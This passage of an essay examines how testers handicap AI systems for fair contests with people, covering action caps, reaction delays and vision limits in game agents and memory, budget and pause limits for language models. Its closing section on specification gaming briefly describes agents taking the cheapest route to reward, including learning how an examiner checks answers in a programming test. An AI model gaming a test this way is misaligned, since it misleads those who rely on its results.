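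DeepMind based the first cap on human statistics, which include unnecessary clicks. MaNa's peak of 615 actions per minute, for example, consisted mostly of switching between selections. A cap based on such peaks lets a machine perform just as many actions, all of them useful.

### Choosing the number

David Choi, one of the paper's lead authors, treated the choice of limits as a research problem. His master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *AlphaStar* (2020), has a chapter on fairness in games and another on AlphaStar's camera, APM limits, delays and observations. Choi values fairness as a proxy for working on the right problem, and argues that changing how a system interacts with a game can change what the game tests. Chess without a time limit becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, while chess at a microsecond per move leaves hardly any room for planning and mainly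 tests the program's efficiency.

This suggests that a cap need not match human speed exactly, as long as the system still has to plan and divide its attention, but it doesn't establish what the cap should be. Korzekwa found the comparison with human speed harder than he had expected. The recordings list every command, but he had trouble separating careful combat orders from routine production and useless clicks.

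A cap on APM doesn't limit precision, which makes the choice even harder. On the ladder, AlphaStar was less accurate than people at targeting locations inside its camera view and more accurate at targeting those outside it. Some players suggested that an agent's clicks should become less accurate as they get faster, as a person's do. This would be more realistic, but the tester would have to calibrate the error as well as the speed.

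Another proposal from the discussion after the matches was to set the cap slightly below human level instead of trying to match it exactly. If the system still won, it would be very hard to attribute the win to speed. A possible starting point is 215 APM, since in Korzekwa's analysis a professional apparently won a game without exceeding that rate in combat.

A loss by the AI is weak evidence of poor strategy under any cap, and a low cap would make it even harder to interpret. A low cap could also rule out strategies that a person could execute, which would give the human player an advantage in what was supposed to be an equal contest.

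The experiment with different caps gives a rough idea of how much strength AlphaStar would have lost under a stricter cap. Halving the ladder cap lowered the rating by only 4 points, while cutting the cap to a quarter lowered the rating by 121 and cutting it to a tenth lowered the rating by 395. DeepMind could probably have halved the cap with very little loss of strength, although only games against people would have shown whether AlphaStar could still reach Grandmaster.

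## Delaying reactions and restricting what a system can see

A cap on actions doesn't stop a system from reacting instantly. An agent limited to one action a second can save that action and use it to dodge an attack the moment the attack begins. To remove this advantage, a tester has to delay the agent's reactions, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar on the ladder. The tester may also have to restrict what the agent sees, because people can't react to something in a part of the game they aren't looking at.

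### Acting on old information

In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) added a delay to agents that played Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast fighting game. Each action went into a queue, and the game executed it a fixed number of steps, d, after the agent chose it. The agent's action at time t is therefore based on what it observed at time t − d, so to act well it has to predict the current state of the game from an old observation.

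The average person takes about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. Melee runs at 60 frames a second, so that is 15 frames. Firoiu and colleagues treated 12 frames, or 200 milliseconds, as the shortest plausible human delay.

A 200-millisecond reaction delay handicaps a racing driver when something happens that the driver could not foresee. A car travels about 17 metres in that time at 300 km/h, and between 5 and 6 metres at 100 km/h, but a driver who knows the car's speed can predict roughly where it will be. If the car ahead suddenly brakes at 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of a falling object, then after 200 milliseconds it is 20 centimetres behind where the driver expected it and 2 metres per second slower. That could easily cause a collision between two cars racing nose to tail. On an empty track, a driver who plans ahead may lose very little.

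Melee is much harder to predict than an empty track. A character can be in any of more than three hundred animation states, such as jumping, rolling or being stunned, and the best action depends on the state. A small difference in distance decides whether an attack hits. The agent also has to account for its own pending actions. Ten possible actions and six places in the queue would allow a million different queues, so the agent could hardly learn a separate response to each.

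Firoiu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the next state of the game from the current state and the next action in the queue. The agent ran this network once for each step of delay, then chose an action for the predicted state. They took the idea from human perception. Optical illusions suggest that people perceive a moving object further along its path than its last observed position, which would help explain how they can return a tennis serve despite their reaction times.

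A delay slows an agent down and also tests how well it anticipates. This seems reasonable in a contest against people, who have to anticipate too. But an agent with good plans may still lose under a delay because it predicts badly.

### Slow reactions and infrequent actions

A system can react slowly and still act very often. The Melee agents that faced a professional player chose an action every other frame, or 1,800 times a minute, although each action reached the game about 200 milliseconds late. Firoiu and colleagues note that top professionals rarely exceed 400 actions a minute, even in StarCraft.

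Sony AI built Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) to play a realistic racing game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agent acted only ten times a second but took just 23 to 30 milliseconds to compute an action and communicate with the game.

Acting less often adds some delay, since new information has to wait for the next decision. At ten decisions a second, the average wait is 50 milliseconds. But the effect on skill can be very small. Wurman and colleagues tried rates from 5 to 60 decisions a second and found no substantial gain above 10. Competitive human drivers use wheels and pedals that let them adjust their controls 60 times a second, more often than the agent could.

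Both effects contributed to the reaction time of OpenAI Five, the system that beat OG at Dota 2. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the system acted on every fourth frame. In June 2018 Greg Brockman of OpenAI put its average reaction time at 82.5 milliseconds, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). He calculated that the system saw an event 1.5 frames after it happened, on average, and could respond one frame later, for a total of 2.5 frames of 33 milliseconds each.

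OpenAI soon raised the reaction time to about 200 milliseconds. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain that in the final system the game ran for four more frames while the network computed its response. Each action therefore came five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, after the event that prompted it. The delay also saved a lot of computing power, so human-like reactions were only part of the reason for it.

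### How much strength survives

Delaying reactions greatly weakened agents that played Super Smash Bros. Melee. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes agents that beat professionals while reacting in 33 milliseconds, compared with over 200 for people. Agents trained with a delay of two or four frames remained fairly strong, but performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames, which is still shorter than a person's reaction time. These agents mainly played Captain Falcon, whose attacks can take about 250 milliseconds to become active. A character with quicker attacks would probably have gained more from fast reactions, and so might have lost more to a delay.

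Firoiu and colleagues then trained agents against the game's hardest built-in opponent, with delays from 0 to 250 milliseconds, and found that longer delays reduced performance dramatically. They also tested six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds. Scores fell significantly in five, and results were mixed in the sixth, Ms. Pac-Man.

The human opponent in a test was Professor Pro, then the top player in the UK and 41st in the world. The delays below include the small delay from acting only on every second frame.

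| Agent | Average delay | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 208 ms | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| With prediction | 208 ms | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| With prediction | 242 ms | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Prediction seems to have helped, but there were very few games. If the two agents with the shorter delay had been equally good, the one with prediction would still have taken all three wins by chance about 15% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from agents that Firoiu and colleagues trained against each other under the same delay. The agent that predicted all the way to the present beat the others by a wide margin, including one that predicted only halfway.

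With a human-like delay, agents that could beat professionals usually lost to one, though prediction recovered part of the difference. How much it recovered is unknown because no agent without a delay played Professor Pro in this test. Computing power limited how much prediction could help. At a delay of about 300 milliseconds, the agent needed so many prediction steps that it could not keep up with the game.

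GT Sophy kept much more of its advantage, at least when driving alone. Wurman and colleagues retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds on the Lago Maggiore track, and all three versions set superhuman lap times. This was a fairly demanding test because people had come closest to matching GT Sophy on that track. In the original time trial there, GT Sophy beat Valerio Gallo by only about two tenths of a second.

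Wurman and colleagues tested the delays only in time trials, where the agent races alone and a delay should matter least. The agent received a map of roughly the next six seconds of the track, and an empty track doesn't change in response to the driver. Other drivers do respond, and they may act in ways the agent doesn't expect. Wurman and colleagues mention that a person may brake for a corner a fraction of a second before the agent would, and that an agent behind them that doesn't expect this will drive into them. The time-trial result therefore doesn't show that a delayed GT Sophy could still beat a team of human drivers.

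The races against people show that fast reactions were not enough to win. In July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy lost 86–70 to four of the world's best drivers. GT Sophy won the October rematch 104–52, after Sony AI had improved the training, enlarged the network and given the agent better opponents to practise against. Its reactions were far faster than a person's both times, so reaction speed cannot explain the change.

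The evidence from Dota 2 is harder to interpret. OpenAI raised its system's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and said it had seen no evidence that gameplay changed. It explained that the system's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes. That may be true, but OpenAI was improving the system in many other ways at the time, and further training could have hidden any harm from the delay. A controlled test would compare two systems trained identically except for the delay. Berner and colleagues say that several training runs of this size would have been prohibitively expensive, although a smaller experiment might have been informative.

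OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019 with an average reaction delay of 217 milliseconds, although Irpan (2019) pointed out that one ranking placed OG only about 11th at the time. It won 99.4% of its games against the public if 3,140 abandoned games are counted as wins, and 99.0% without them. A system with roughly human reaction times could therefore beat nearly everyone in a version of the game limited to 17 of the 117 heroes. It is unknown how much stronger it would have been with a delay of 80 milliseconds.

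Irpan thought OpenAI Five's reaction times at the finals looked more believable than before, while OG's captain still complained that its reflexes were faster than his team's. They may both have been right. The usual figure for human reaction time, 250 milliseconds, comes from controlled experiments. Berner and colleagues say it probably underestimates how long people take in a real game, where a player has to notice an event among many others and decide how to respond. OpenAI Five could respond within 267 milliseconds to anything visible, with any of its five heroes, throughout the match, regardless of what else was happening. A fixed delay removes instant reflexes but leaves the system with perfect attention. A more human-like delay would be longer for complicated or surprising events, though someone would have to work out how much longer.

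### Handicapping a trained agent, or training a handicapped one

A tester can add a delay to a finished agent or train a new agent with the delay in place. A delay added only for the test also penalises the agent for being unfamiliar with it. For example, an agent that has learned to turn until its target is in the middle of the screen will turn too far every time, though it could learn to stop early if it trained with the delay.

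DeepMind tried both methods with agents that played capture the flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game. Each team tries to steal the other's flag, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes tests of the agents against 40 people with experience of such games. The agents won more often than strong human players, but they also tagged faster and more accurately. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their attempts succeeded, compared with 48% for people.

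These times include more than reaction time, since a player may first have to turn towards the opponent. They are probably more relevant to the game than a laboratory measure, because turning and aiming are part of playing.

Jaderberg and colleagues then made the agents worse at tagging, without retraining them, and had them play a team of scripted bots. With tagging accuracy reduced to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people did, though their average lead in flags was similar. Slowing their tags to an average of 375 milliseconds did not change their win rate, but at 448 milliseconds it fell to 85%.

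This suggests that the agents did not depend heavily on fast tagging, but the test has two weaknesses. Even the slowest agents for which Jaderberg and colleagues give a figure were quicker than the average person. The handicap also affected only tagging, so the agents could still move and respond to everything else at full speed.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) ran a more thorough test in *Capture the Flag*, training agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won only 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. If the lag added directly to the undelayed agents' 258 milliseconds, the delayed agents would have taken about 525 milliseconds to attempt a tag, close to the human average. They may have learned in training to make up some of the delay by anticipating, but people can do that too.

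The agents with delayed reactions tagged opponents about as often as people did, but won because they captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. This is some of the best evidence from any of these games that an agent's advantage did not come from its reflexes.

It is less clear how much the delay weakened the agents. Two professional games testers, whom DeepMind had asked to look for weaknesses, won 25% of games against the original agents on changing maps. Testers won 30% against the delayed agents, which suggests the delay had a small effect. But in the first tournament, all-human teams never beat all-agent teams, so a 21% win rate might be a considerable improvement for ordinary players. The conditions may have differed, so the comparison is only rough.

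The testers also found a weakness unrelated to reaction speed. On one fixed map, they studied the routes that the original agents preferred, drew their own maps and coordinated their movements to avoid those routes. After six hours of practice, they could win consistently. When the map changed from game to game, they could not find a strategy that worked every time.

A tester who wants to explain a past win has to handicap the agent that won, because an agent retrained under a delay may have learned a different way to play. Training under the limit is the better way to find out whether a machine can win without superhuman speed. It is also fairer in a contest with known rules, since the human players will have spent years practising with their own reaction times. Success under a delay the agent was not trained with is especially convincing, because the agent has overcome unfamiliar controls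 as well as the loss of speed.

### Data, pixels and cameras

At each decision, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values describing the visible part of the game, rather than an image of the screen. Berner and colleagues chose this because they wanted to study planning, not vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing power they needed.

"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" says that OpenAI Five received only information that a human player could also obtain, without a few small things that people can see. The paper acknowledges that the system saw everything at once, without having to click, but does not consider this a significant bias in the comparison with people. That seems optimistic, because a player who is checking an opponent's items is not watching the fight, and may react late to an attack for that reason alone.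 A system that sees everything at once never loses this time, so it still has an advantage in speed when a tester delays its reactions to 250 milliseconds.

The Quake agents received the pixels of their own first-person view and acted through a simulated gamepad. This was much closer to what people had, but the image was only 84 by 84 pixels, and the agents could hardly hit anything far away. They made only 0.5% of their tags from more than five map units away, compared with 17% for people. The low resolution restricted their sight well beyond human limits, so they had to win at close range.

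GT Sophy received exact data. Wurman and colleagues listed how it differed from its human opponents, and some of the differences favoured the people.

| | GT Sophy | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Exact coordinates of the edges, but no view of kerbs or the surface beyond them | A less precise view, which included kerbs and surfaces |
| Other cars | Exact position, speed and acceleration, as clear behind as in front, but each car was a single point | The whole shape of each car, but only mirrors or a change of view for cars behind |
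| Own car | The load and slip angle of every tyre | A less precise sense of how the car was behaving |
| Controls | Steering, throttle and brake | Also gears and traction control |

GT Sophy practised only against opponents that could see in every direction, so it never learned to exploit a human driver's blind spots, as it might have against opponents that had them. An agent's tactics depend on what its opponents can see in training as well as on what it can see itself.

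Later agents for the same series of games received less exact data. Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced part of it with information extracted from the screen image, and their agent still drove at the level of expert humans. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) counted a vision-based agent as superhuman only if it beat the fastest of more than 130,000 human lap times in each scenario. The experiments treated GT Sophy, which had exact data, as the upper limit for such an agent's performance.

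Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, extended this to races against other cars. When it races, their agent uses only the view from its own car and the car's sensors. It can't see the whole track or every opponent at once, so it uses a recurrent network to carry information forward from earlier moments. Lee and colleagues also had a practical reason for removing the exact data. A game can supply the position of every car, but on a real track this would take equipment outside the car.

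They call their agent champion-level and report that it consistently beat the game's built-in drivers. Those drivers are a much easier test than the professionals who raced GT Sophy, so beating them is weaker evidence than beating people. The result does show that an agent can race competitively in the game without knowing every car's exact position.

The agent was less restricted in training than in racing. Reinforcement learning often uses a second network, called a critic, to guide the agent's learning by estimating how well things are going. Lee and colleagues gave the critic the exact data that the agent lacked, so the agent learned with help from information it could not use in a race. The black-box approach of *When Are We Done with Games?* would presumably allow this, but someone who cares about equal experience might object.

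Neither these agents nor Groktimus watched a monitor through a camera, as Musk's rule for Grok 5 would require. A camera would add some blur and glare, and a short delay while it captured and transmitted each image. These would handicap the machine, but it may keep its main visual advantage.

People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so a League of Legends player who glances at the small map in the corner of the screen briefly loses sight of the details of the fight. A camera can capture the whole screen sharply, so a system that meets Musk's condition could still read the map and follow the fight at once. The tester could remove this advantage by blurring everything outside a small area and making the system spend time moving that area.

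## Limiting memory, tools and thinking time in language models

Testers can limit how much a language model remembers, which tools it uses, how long it thinks, how many attempts it gets, how much money it spends and how much text it is trained on. These limits take the place of caps on reaction speed and clicking, which don't apply to a model that answers in text. Testers measure several of them in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

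| Limit | How testers set it | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | How many tokens the model can take into account at once | Working memory, very loosely |
| Stored notes | Which text carries over from one step to the next | Pencil and paper |
| Tools and search | Whether the model can run code or look things up | A calculator, a computer or a library |
| Reasoning | Tokens of intermediate reasoning, or a setting for effort | Time to think |
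| Attempts | Number of separate runs | Retaking a test |
| Money | The price of the tokens | Wages, roughly |
| Training text | Number of words | The words a child hears and reads while growing up |

Of these limits, restrictions on tools carry over best from people to models, because an examiner can take away a person's calculator and a model's ability to run code, and both lose something similar. Limiting context length is a poor match for the limits of human memory. A model can consult thousands of lines word for word, which nobody can do from memory, but once the harness deletes those lines the model retains nothing of them, whereas a person usually remembers the gist.

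A tester can also run a model repeatedly from the same blank start, whereas people who retake a test remember their first try. If a model has a one in three chance of solving a problem, three independent runs have about a 70% chance of producing at least one solution.

A minute of human thought has no natural equivalent in tokens. Many testers don't look for one and set limits in machine units such as tokens instead. For example, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test on unsolved mathematics problems in which each model gets four runs per problem, a million tokens of output per run, and tools for Python, the command line and web search.

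### Counting moves and leaving thought free

ARC-AGI-3 does use a human yardstick, but only for actions. It is a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The game doesn't change until the player moves. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the games are turn-based rather than real-time so that they test reasoning, not reflexes.

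If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI needs a actions, its score for the level is

score = (the smaller of h / a and 1.15)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The cap of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the AI completed. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, since by then it could earn at most 4% for that level.

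Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline is roughly the middle result among those who completed the level, so people who got stuck don't lower it. An average person would therefore score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) likewise notes that systems lose no points for slow reasoning or extra computation. But the testers did limit people's time, asking them to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopping them after 30, although the median attempt lasted only 7.4 minutes.

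*ARC-AGI-3* presents the action count as a single measure of data, time, computing power and risk. This seems too generous, because a system can take fewer actions by computing more, for instance by working through many possible moves before making one. The count better measures how much experience a player needs to learn a game. Even here, people had little reason to save moves, since they earned $5 for each game they solved, however many moves it took. But according to OpenAI, the models didn't know how they would be scored either.

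### What the harness lets a model remember

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%, and OpenAI examined the official harness for the cause. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving a record of past moves with brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold no more than about 42 pictures.

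OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced old history with a summary when the conversation grew too long, a method called compaction. With these two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

People don't forget their plan after every move, so the official harness limited the model's memory to well below a human's. But the model also had an advantage, because it could reread its notes exactly while the human testers had no scratch pad.

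In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, identical for every company's models, in which the model must select what to write down and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness adds the company's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores and costs on a private set of games.

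| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The amount of reasoning made hardly any difference with the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, more reasoning mostly helped, though Astra did worse with low effort than with none. The foundation's policy is to use a single run, so some of these differences may be chance. Still, Astra mainly needed memory to play these games, and a tester who had used only the Standard harness might have wrongly concluded that it needed a lot of reasoning.

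OpenAI's launch page claimed that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize gives two reasons for keeping the Standard harness. The first is that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, which is a good reason. The second is that the foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games with this harness. This belief is more debatable, since a person who lost every unwritten thought after each move would probably play badly too, and nobody would take this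 as a sign of low intelligence.

The launch paper also argued against harnesses built for these particular games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Such a harness may contain a good deal of its designers' intelligence. This is much less of a worry with the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI uses the same kind of memory in its ordinary products.

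The 62.7% score measures how well Astra learns when it has to choose what to write down, and the 99.9% score measures how well it learns when it also keeps its own reasoning. The higher score seems more relevant for a comparison with people, because they keep their thoughts between moves. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation accepted that this surpassed human parity by its own measure, but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

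Astra's 62.7% and the average tester's 48% come from different games, so they can't be compared directly. The foundation's documents also contradict each other about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the unpublished games as significantly more difficult, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public ones as harder.

Even the 99.9% result came from unequal resources. That run cost about $342 for each of the set's 55 games, while the foundation paid people about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. The foundation's testing policy also sets a cap of $10,000 per run, which every Astra run exceeded.

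Tools widen the gap further. In a separate test, Astra was allowed to write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code. ARC Prize could have given the testers a way to run code too, but few members of the public would write a maze solver within 20 minutes.

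### A budget of $300 per problem

FrontierMath Erdős gives a model $300 and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove a conjecture. The model gets one attempt at each of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of them open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them for their difficulty and interest. The model must write its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the conjectures and that four other models solved none.

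Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) wanted a fixed budget in *FrontierMath Erdős* because AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what these cost. Giving every model the same budget for the same problems makes the success rate meaningful and lets readers compare models, whether or not the budget resembles a human limit.

The limits on Epoch AI's agent don't resemble human ones. Erdős posed one of the conjectures in 1931, and mathematicians have had the decades since then to work on it. They also don't normally have to write their proofs in Lean, which can be a huge job. An OpenAI model's solution to a different Erdős problem was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. On the other hand, the agent could delegate work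 to further agents, use computer algebra software and search 476,000 mathematics papers. Giving a machine the same hours as the contestants in a mathematics olympiad comes closer to a human-like limit.

A dollar limit also depends on the prices used to calculate spending. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the harness charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. The real prices turned out to be about twice as high. Astra disproved the 1931 conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the true cost was $405, above the $300 limit. Astra therefore solved two conjectures (3%) at the real prices, whereas the same proofs would have given it three (4%) at the provisional ones. The wrong prices may also have affected how Astra worked, because its budget tool still showed about $140 available when it had really spent $300.

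The 72-hour limit seems to have mattered much less. Astra's two successful attempts took 15 and 16 hours, and its failed attempts ended when the money ran out.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with larger budgets and different versions of the agent. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It disproved one of them in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time, but solved two others in only one of three attempts each, for $363 and $617. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each in the benchmark run. Another 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures solved none of them.

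This is the beginning of a rough handicap curve, with the budget as the limit. It is rough because the number of attempts and the agent's setup changed along with the budget. A larger budget yields more solutions, apparently at a steeply rising price.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which credits many of the solutions to OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Astra's 3% was an estimate of what one model could do for $300. As an estimate of the most that AI could do with these problems, it would have been badly wrong within two months.

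### Pausing the game while the model thinks

Language models are often too slow to play video games in real time, so testers pause the game for them, as the organiser of the Mortal Kombat match did. *AutoPILOT* (2026) reports that most language-model agents that play games pause the game while the model writes its answer, and that many benchmarks do too. Unlike the cap on AlphaStar's actions, which took away a speed advantage, these pauses help the AI by making up for its slowness.

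*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten games, mostly from the 1990s. To separate reasoning from reaction time, it included a Lite version that pauses the game while the model thinks. The best models completed 0.48% of the full benchmark and 1.6% of the Lite version.

The apparent threefold gain from pausing may come entirely from averaging over fewer games. In the live version, the two best models each completed 4.8% of *Kirby's Dream Land* and scored zero on the other nine games, for an average of 0.48%. The Lite test set has only three games, and 4.8% on one game with zero on the other two averages exactly 1.6%.

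A more recent experiment used the same tasks throughout. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, gave models 50 tasks in games and on simulated websites, such as steering a snake towards apples or winning an auction before it closes. They ran the tasks with the clock paused and with the clock running. They also used a token clock, which moves the task forward by an amount that depends on how much the model writes. If a model generates n tokens before acting, the delay in seconds is

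delay = n / 64

so 640 tokens of reasoning and output cost it ten seconds, however fast the company's computers are.

| Model, at high reasoning effort | Paused | Token clock | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Slow computers explain only part of the drop, because both models lost at least half of their successes even when time was measured only by the number of tokens they generated. This token clock is probably the closest thing to a general way to convert thinking into time, but Tang and colleagues based it on how fast models typically write, and it doesn't show how much human thinking a model's tokens correspond to.

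Pausing a game while a model thinks hides timing errors that a person would have to avoid. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *Snake*, in which one model chose a left turn that was safe when it looked at the board. The model took 824 milliseconds to reply, but the snake moved every 667, so the turn came a step late and the snake died. The paper also reports that letting the game run while models think can reverse which of two models does better.

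Pausing the clock also means the model doesn't have to decide how long to think, and that decision is arguably part of the skill. More reasoning helped all six models that Tang and colleagues tested with the clock paused, but it had mixed effects when the clock was running. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent combining quick reactions with slower planning did better under time pressure than agents that used only one of them.

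People in the *Realtime-Bench* study were not given a pause to think. They completed 72.0% of the games, while the best agent completed 31.7%. On the web tasks, people completed only 7.3% and Astra completed 52.2%. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules. If so, a pause would have helped people too, and a test that pauses only for the model gives it unlimited time to think while people have to hurry.

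Whether a pause is reasonable depends on the task. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) observes that in coding and most other work on a computer, nothing changes until the model acts, so pausing while it thinks makes the test only slightly less realistic. If a game would normally keep moving, the tester can pause it and then make up the missed time. *OmniGameArena* (2026) does this by measuring how long the model took and running the game forward by that amount before carrying out the action.

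### Limiting what a model has read

Pauses and budgets restrict a model during a test but don't limit what it learned beforehand. ARC Prize's rules for outside submissions cap running costs at $10,000 but don't limit the money or computing power used in pre-training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text. While solving a puzzle from ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it, so its training data probably included such puzzles.

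In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, entrants train a language model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a stricter track. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) calls this a developmentally realistic number and contrasts it with the trillions of words used to train current models. One trillion words is 10,000 times the larger limit.

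The BabyLM challenge aims to find cheaper ways to train language models, but it also has a scientific purpose. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, hope to connect the training of language models with the study of human cognition. They have also added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. If a model learns a rule of grammar from 100 million words, that much text is enough for at least one kind of learner, though children might still learn the rule in some other way.

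So far, the limit on training text has been more human-like in amount than in content. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first two BabyLM collections was developmentally plausible, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. Better text would not remove all the difficulties. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that when a model learns from so little text, its design, training method and starting point largely determine the result. To draw conclusions about people, researchers would then need independent reasons to think that these resemble something in the human mind. They would also have to explain why a model trained on what children hear should predict how adults process language.

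## Legitimate advantage, exploit and fair contest

A calculator is an ordinary tool in an engineer's office but a way to cheat on a school arithmetic test. Similarly, a machine's built-in advantages can be a legitimate part of doing a task well or a means of specification gaming, which defeats the task's purpose. Telling which requires looking at the task as well as the system.

### Why an agent takes the cheapest route

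An agent rewarded only for winning gets the same reward whether it wins by planning well or by acting fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it wins half its games against a fixed opponent, and that a day of training adds five percentage points if it goes into faster control but only one if it goes into better planning. Planning is harder to learn partly because the benefit of a good plan appears many minutes later, after the agent has made thousands of other decisions that might have caused it. Training will therefore mostly improve control. After nine days the agent wins 95% of its games without having learned much strategy, and even perfect planning could add only another five points.

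An agent that trains against copies of itself partly avoids this problem, because its opponents get faster too. But the copies can keep refining the same easy skill for a long time, which may be why AlphaStar's agents became weaker when DeepMind loosened the cap on their actions.

The cheapest route isn't always speed. In a programming test, it may be to find out how the examiner checks the answers.

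### Three questions to ask about an advantage

It is better to ask whether the designer would have ruled out a system's way of winning if they had seen it in advance than whether they intended it. Taken literally, the question of intent is too strict. Gerald Tesauro did not plan the unusual opening moves that TD-Gammon found in backgammon, and those moves were among the most valuable things it produced.

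A tester can also ask whether the result still serves the exercise's purpose. This is usually the most useful question, but an exercise may have several purposes, and its organizers may disagree about which one matters.

The last question is whether the rules would forbid a person from doing the same thing. Rules for people usually exist before the machine plays, so nobody can adjust them to suit the result. But people only write rules against things people can do. A StarCraft tournament doesn't need to ban AlphaStar's bursts of action in combat if no human player can produce them. Some rules also exist for reasons that don't apply to a machine.

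### The head-on attack

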